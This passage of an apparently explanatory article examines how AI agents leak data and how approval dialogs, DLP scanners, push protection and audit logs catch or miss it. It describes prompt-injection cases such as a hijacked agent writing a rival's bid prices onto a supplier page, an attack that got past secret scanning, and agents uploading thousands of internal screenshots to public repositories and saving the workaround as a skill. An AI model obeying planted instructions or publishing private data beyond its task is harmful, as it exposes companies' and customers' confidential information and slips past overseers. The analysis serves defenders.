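Both dialogs contain the stolen prices, and a manager who had just asked for a comparison of bids would expect to see prices. Nothing in the first dialog looks wrong, but to miss the problem in the second, she would have to overlook the sawmill's name next to its rivals' prices.

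The application has to look up the page's sharing settings itself, as Microsoft's software does when it fetches the members of a Teams channel, rather than ask the model who can read the page. A hijacked model could describe the page as internal, and *Agents of Chaos* suggests that even a model that hasn't been hijacked may get this wrong. The application also has to show the whole text. In the WhatsApp attack, a long run of spaces pushed part of it out of view.

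### How often people click through

There are few good figures on how carefully people read these dialogs. Meta warns of users "blindly confirming" a warning but doesn't estimate how many do.

Attention would fade because a checker would so rarely see stolen data. Suppose an agent on a support desk drafts 300 replies a day, and a member of staff spends 30 seconds checking each one, or two and a half hours in total. If one reply in 10,000 contains stolen data, the checker will see one about every 33 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Staff under pressure will check faster or stop checking.

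Requiring users to watch the agent also has problems. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has a Watch Mode that is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent carried on after he switched to another application. This was one person's test just after the launch, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. More broadly, Willison objects that leaving security decisions to users puts an unfair burden on them.

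GitHub rejected approval as the general solution for its workflows, arguing that manual gates "create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose". Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software restrictions for today's agents, but concedes that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for an agent that works in the background, as the one in GitLost did.

These objections apply to asking about every write. An application that can look up who will be able to read the text can ask only when a write would reach someone outside the organisation. The timber agent could then fill in the internal comparison page without interrupting anyone, and the manager would see a dialog only when the agent edited one of the four delivery pages. Each dialog would ask whether the named people may see the text, which she can answer from her knowledge of the business. She doesn't need to understand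 prompt injection or work out whether the agent has been hijacked.

Requiring approval for writes that outsiders can read helps much less on a support desk, where nearly every reply goes to an outsider. Staff would see the same kind of approval dialog all day, and restricting what the agent can read is a better use of their time.

A list of readers also shows only who has access now. To stop the catalogue trick, the application would have to ask for approval again when someone publishes the catalogue or invites a new reader, and show what the agent had added.

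Naming the readers in an approval dialog doesn't always give the approver enough information to refuse a write. In GitLost, a dialog could have told a maintainer that anyone on the internet could read the comment, but the maintainer already knew that replies to public issues are public. To refuse the comment, the maintainer would have needed to know that its text came from a private repository. An application can show that only if it has tracked what the agent read.

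## Scanning what agents write and logging it

An application that hasn't tracked what an agent read can still inspect what the agent writes. Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing text and files for sensitive data. If it finds any, it blocks the transfer, warns the user or alerts the security team. Companies used it on email and file uploads long before they had agents. When it misses something, they have to work out from their logs what data got out and who could read it.

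### How a scanner recognises sensitive data

DLP products mostly rely on patterns, fingerprints and trained classifiers.

A pattern describes the shape of a piece of data. Many API keys, for example, start with a prefix that identifies the provider, followed by a long random string. Patterns are fast and raise few false alarms when the format is distinctive, but someone has to add each new format. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) lists a Cloudflare account token added in April, and shows whether GitHub blocks each type of secret or only reports it. Patterns can't recognise a password that somebody made up, and they are useless for finding salaries or product plans.

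A fingerprint identifies a document that the company has registered. One common method computes a short code from every run of, say, eight consecutive words, so a 1,000-word contract produces 993 codes. The scanner computes codes from outgoing text in the same way and looks for matches. It can therefore recognise a paragraph copied from the contract without storing the contract.

Agents often reword what they read instead of copying it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If the furniture maker registered all four timber bids and the agent put three prices into a sentence of its own, the sentence would probably match none of the codes.

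Fingerprinting depends on registering sensitive documents in advance, and no one will have registered everything that matters. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an agent, not hijacked, that had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal threat reports. It used them to write an assessment for ClawdINT, a public site where agents post their analyses, and credited the source correctly. A scanner looking for credentials would have found none, and a fingerprint would have worked only if the firm had registered the reports and the agent had kept their wording.

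A trained classifier learns from examples what a contract, a medical note or a password usually looks like. It can recognise data that has no fixed format and that nobody has registered, but it makes more mistakes, so developers restrict it to limit false alarms. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024) describes an AI password detector that did not scan images, issues or pull requests and was not used to block uploads. GitHub may have expanded it since, but that version would not have scanned a comment written by an agent.

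None of these methods can determine from the text alone whether a write is a leak. For example, a number on a sawmill's delivery page could be the sawmill's own price, which is harmless, or a rival's price, which is a leak.

### Beside the agent, at a gateway or in the service

| Where the scanner runs | What it can inspect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| On the machine with the agent | Prompts, shell commands, file reads and tool calls | Agents on machines without the scanner |
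| At a gateway between agents and connectors | Tool calls from every agent that uses the gateway | Shell commands and browser actions that take another route |
| In the service that receives the write | Writes to that service, whichever agent made them | Writes to other services |

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, offers a scanner of the first type for Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. According to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), the scanner checks the developer's prompt before the model receives it, and each command, file read or MCP call before the agent carries it out. If it finds a credential, it stops the step. It also checks what a tool returns, but can only notify the user of a credential found there, because the action has already happened.

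A scanner in this position can read the text before it is encrypted, but it runs on the same machine as the agent. Installing it adds a few settings to the agent's own configuration, so a company would need to prevent a hijacked agent with shell access from removing them.

### Push protection in GitHub's MCP server

Push protection is a scanner that runs on GitHub's servers. It began as a check on pushes, which upload code changes to GitHub, and it blocks any push that contains a credential it recognises. In August 2025, GitHub extended it to the remote version of its MCP server, which GitHub hosts.

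When an agent calls a tool on a public repository, the server scans the inputs that the model filled in. If it finds a credential, it refuses the call and returns an explanation and a link that lets the user go ahead anyway. GitHub presented the feature as a defence against prompt injection. The scan doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so it still works when the agent has been hijacked.

GitHub's newer scanning tools, introduced in March (GitHub, 2026) and made generally available in May (GitHub, 2026), depend on the agent to run the scan. A developer asks the agent to check the current changes for credentials, and the agent sends the code to GitHub's scanner. This catches credentials included by mistake, but an attacker who hijacks the agent won't tell it to run the scan.

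GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether push protection for its MCP server covers private repositories. GitHub states on its page about the server that push protection is on by default for private repositories covered by its paid Advanced Security products, but *What is push protection?* limits the MCP protection to public repositories. A team that relies on it for private repositories should test it by trying to post a fake credential.

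GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that the feature doesn't stop leaks of anything other than credentials, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan. Push protection would have let through both the Pacman exploit and GitLost, because neither published a credential. Scanning doesn't catch every credential either. Techzine lists secret scanning among the protections that Guan got past in Comment and Control.

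### Microsoft Purview

Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for classifying and protecting company data, covers more than GitHub's scanner because Microsoft also runs the mailboxes, file storage and chats where its customers keep that data. Its DLP rules can use patterns, fingerprints and classifiers. They can also partly account for the audience, for instance by blocking a message full of customer records only if a recipient is outside the company.

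These rules apply to email that an agent sends from a company mailbox, just as they apply to an employee's email. In Zenity's test, a rule about sending customer records to external recipients might have held the Salesforce records, if the company had written one and the records had matched it.

Purview can also restrict what Microsoft's Copilot assistant reads. An administrator can stop Copilot from using files and emails with a certain sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential". This works only if the files and emails have been labelled. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise labelled emails in users' sent and drafts folders despite such a policy.

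In 2025 Microsoft began giving agents their own identities, so rules can now be written for an agent as well as for the person it works for. An agent that a developer installs without telling anyone has no such identity. When an agent edits a Notion page through an MCP server, the text goes to a service that Microsoft doesn't run, so Microsoft Purview could inspect it only on the laptop or as it leaves the company's network.

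### The passwords in Claude Code's settings files

Few vendors publish how much their scanners miss. The security firm Apiiro produced some figures in November 2026 while studying a different problem.

Claude Code asks its user before running most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Claude Code tells Git, the software that tracks changes to a project, to leave this file out of uploads. But it stores that instruction in the developer's personal settings on one computer, so Git won't leave the file out if somebody copies the project to another machine.

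Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub pages, and 1,122 of them held at least one real secret. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets in those copies gave direct access to a database, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. They included 122 Supabase service-role keys, which give access to the kind of privileged account that exposed the API keys in the Supabase demonstration.

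Apiiro then ran two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the files.

| Result | Files | Share of the 1,122 |
|---|---|---|
| gitleaks flagged the file | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog flagged the file | 643 | 57% |
| At least one flagged it | 907 | 81% |
| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19% |

The scanners agreed on only 300 files, so running both finds far more than running either alone. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports Apiiro's explanation that the scanners miss secrets because they look for key formats, while a password typed into a command looks like ordinary text.

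The true detection rates may be lower, because the 1,122 files include only those in which Apiiro itself recognised a secret. Apiiro also didn't test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The rates cover only one type of settings file, and an agent's comments or emails could be easier or harder to scan. No comparable public figures seem to exist for fingerprints or classifiers on agents' writing.

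Blocking the file by name would have worked better here. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains how a team can reject any upload that adds a file with this name. The rule doesn't have to recognise a password, so it would have stopped the 215 files that both scanners missed. It would also have stopped about 103,000 harmless copies, but that isn't a problem because the file doesn't belong in a shared project. The rule applies only to newly added files, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

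Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that the exposed files must have been created by hand, since the program excludes the ones it creates. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and disagreed. In Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), the firm says every secret was in a rule with exactly the form the permission prompt writes. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

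### One leak among 20,000 writes

A scanner that catches most leaks can still be nearly useless if its false alarms bury the real ones.

Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 writes a day, counting comments, page edits and messages, and that one of them contains stolen data. The scanner has a 90% chance of catching that one, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which comes to about 200 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is the real one is:

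0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.45%

Security staff would have to check more than 200 alarms for each leak they found. The table shows what happens with a more precise scanner, assuming each check takes three minutes.

| Harmless writes flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.45% | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 4.3% | 1 hour |
| 0.01% | 2 | 31% | 6 minutes |

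Some of the scanner's alarms are correct on a day like this, when data is being stolen. On most days nobody steals anything, so every alarm is false. The AI check in GitHub's safe outputs has the same problem, and a false alarm there also blocks a legitimate reply.

The share of a scanner's alarms that are real depends as much on how common secrets are as on how good the scanner is. About 1.1% of the settings files that Apiiro examined held a secret. If gitleaks, which caught only half of them, had also flagged 1% of the clean files, it would have raised about 1,030 false alarms along with its 564 real ones. Roughly 35% of its alarms would have been real, compared with 0.45% for the supposedly better scanner in the example. Strict rules therefore work best where secrets tend to collect.

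Checking who can read the destination also narrows the search. If only 500 of the 20,000 writes go somewhere an outsider can read, the company could scan just those. False alarms would fall from 200 to about five, and the chance that an alarm is real would rise to 15%. The leak would still be among the 500, unless the thief is an insider or an outsider gets access to the page only later, as in the catalogue trick.

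### PixelLeak: 13,000 screenshots that no scanner stopped

The screenshots that coding agents accidentally posted on public GitHub pages are a good test of these defences, because the agents weren't trying to evade monitoring. The security firm Glow reported them in *PixelLeak*, and TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of affected organisations at 343.

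The images included a financial firm's internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Within a week, more than a dozen of one software vendor's agents had saved the workaround as a skill, a set of stored instructions that an agent reuses. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings with descriptions of unreleased features.

Most scanners read text, and these were pictures. Some DLP products can extract the words from an image and apply their usual rules, which might have caught the billing records at the manufacturer. That would have worked less well on a screenshot of a new feature, which may contain only menus and buttons. Fingerprints wouldn't have helped, because the agent had taken the screenshot minutes earlier and nobody could have registered it.

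The descriptions that the vendor's agents posted were text, but ordinary prose about a product doesn't resemble a credential.

The scanners were also in the wrong places. Agents made these uploads from the command line, so a gateway that inspects only MCP calls would have missed them. A network filter would have recorded only a developer's laptop connecting to GitHub. GitHub received every image but had no particular reason to think that pictures in a personal account belonged to the account holder's employer.

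Company logs failed for a related reason. Help Net Security also reported that in 93% of cases the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. GitHub's audit log for an organisation covers events in the organisation's own repositories. When an employee's agent creates a repository in the employee's account, the event goes into the employee's personal security log, which the company can't read.

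Even a team that knew which account to check could have missed the images. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for reviewers. It attaches them to a release, GitHub's term for a packaged version of a project, so the repository can look empty in its list of files. Glow therefore advises companies to start with everyone who contributes to their private code, including people who have left, and to check those people's releases and gists (short shared snippets) as well as their files.

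In Glow's reproduction, the agent wrote in its own record of its work why it had created a public repository. The command that creates one is plain text and runs on the laptop. A rule requiring the agent to ask before creating anything public would probably have stopped many of these leaks without examining any images. It might not have covered gitshot, which does the publishing itself.

GitHub also offers company-managed accounts, which can't create public repositories. A hijacked agent could still create one if the developer's laptop is also signed in to a personal account.

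GitHub's command-line program gained an option for attaching images on 1 September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), four weeks before Glow published. This removed the original obstacle, except on the version of GitHub that companies host themselves, where the option isn't available. Agents that saved the old workaround as a skill may also keep using it until somebody deletes the skill.

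Glow sells software that monitors AI on employees' computers, so it benefits from the conclusion that company-level audits aren't enough. Mynavi News notes that the firm didn't explain how it found and counted the images or say whether any outsider had taken them. But the argument about where the images were doesn't depend on the exact count.

### What a log needs to show

A log can't prevent a leak, but without one a company may never learn what the agent did. An audit log normally records who did what, to which object and when. For the sawmill's theft, it would show that the manager edited the delivery page at 10:42 on Tuesday. The edit did come from her account, but the entry would be almost useless to an investigator because it wouldn't show that the agent made the edit.

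| What to record | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read in that run, and who wrote it | Where the stolen data and the planted instructions came from |
| The user's request and the text the model received before the write | Whether the user asked for the write |
| The exact text written, with attachments | What left |
| The destination and the account that owns it | Where to remove the data |
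| Who could read the destination then, and any later change | Who may have a copy |
| Whether a person or an agent acted, in which session and with which token | Which other writes to check |

A log can preserve everything the model received, in order, so that a person can find a hidden instruction, such as a paragraph in white text at the end of a bid, and see that the unusual write came soon after it. The person still can't be certain from the log which sentence the model followed.

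The information is usually split between systems. The workspace provider has the edit and the page's sharing settings, but no record of what the agent read elsewhere. The application that runs the agent has the bids, the hidden paragraph and the edit, but no record of the clerk who was added to the page a month later. An investigator needs a shared session number to join the two sets of records, or has to match them by time.

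### What GitHub, Microsoft and Google record

GitHub's audit log records the account, action, repository and time, and goes back 180 days. It keeps Git events, such as someone copying a repository, for only seven days. It doesn't record the text of comments, so if someone deletes a comment containing private code, the notification email may be the only copy left.

An agent that uses its user's token appears in the log as the user. Companies on GitHub's Enterprise plan can see what type of token was used for an event, but this distinguishes the agent from the user only if the agent has its own token.

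By default, Claude Code adds a line naming itself as a co-author of the changes it submits. Apiiro used these lines to find that Claude had co-written the change that touched the settings file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects. Developers can turn the line off, so the true share is probably higher. The line also doesn't show whether the developer or the agent decided to include the file.

Microsoft records its users' exchanges with Copilot in Purview's audit log. An entry identifies the files that Copilot used, while the text of the conversation is stored separately. The list of files is the most useful part for investigating a theft, but it could be incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, the log might not show that anyone had opened the file. Microsoft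 fixed this but didn't notify its customers, according to Korman, so a company searching its older logs would not have known about the problem.

Google's log of Drive events comes closest to recording who could read a file. Its entries include the file's visibility, such as private, shared within the company or shared outside it. These categories don't name the readers, so an investigator has to go through earlier sharing events to find out which outsiders had access, and check the membership of any group the file was shared with.

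Logs may be deleted before a slow theft is complete. In the catalogue trick, a write made in November might become public in June, when a log that goes back only 180 days no longer contains it.

Keeping full logs for longer also creates a risk, because they contain any sensitive data the agent read or wrote. Apiiro's total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it also counted older versions of the settings file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and transcripts of agents' conversations that developers had published with their code.

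### After the data is public

Push protection acts before anyone outside can read the text. Every other alarm comes afterwards, when someone may already have copied it. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a test in which the researcher Idan Ben Ari left fake Amazon credentials in public places. Someone tried them after about two minutes on GitHub and less than one on npm, a public library of software packages, so a person who checks an alarm an hour later is too late.

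Deleting leaked text may not remove every copy, because GitHub and similar services keep old versions of a project after its owners delete or replace them. Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024) reports research by Aqua Security on credentials that remained reachable there for years. Most scanners download a project the usual way, which leaves out these old versions, and Aqua calculated that they miss almost 18% of secrets as a result. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the cloud security firm Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working credentials on GitHub, many of them in deleted copies, gists and developers' own repositories.

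Copies also spread to other services, where they remain after the file is deleted from the original project. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (April 2026) reports that the security firm Lakera found working credentials in 33 of 428 npm copies of the file that Claude Code creates. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in packaged programs on Docker Hub, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single package.

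Apiiro therefore advises replacing every credential the file ever held before tidying up the project, because this makes all copies of the old credentials useless. Many owners don't do this. GitGuardian counted 31,088 different credentials that had appeared on GitHub in these settings files since January 2025, and 5,343 of them still worked when it detected them.

A company can't replace a customer's billing history, an employee's salary or the design of an unreleased product. It can take the page down, ask anyone known to have a copy to delete it, and try to find out who else looked. Finding out who looked is hard on a public GitHub page, because GitHub gives the owner a count of visitors for the past two weeks but not their names.
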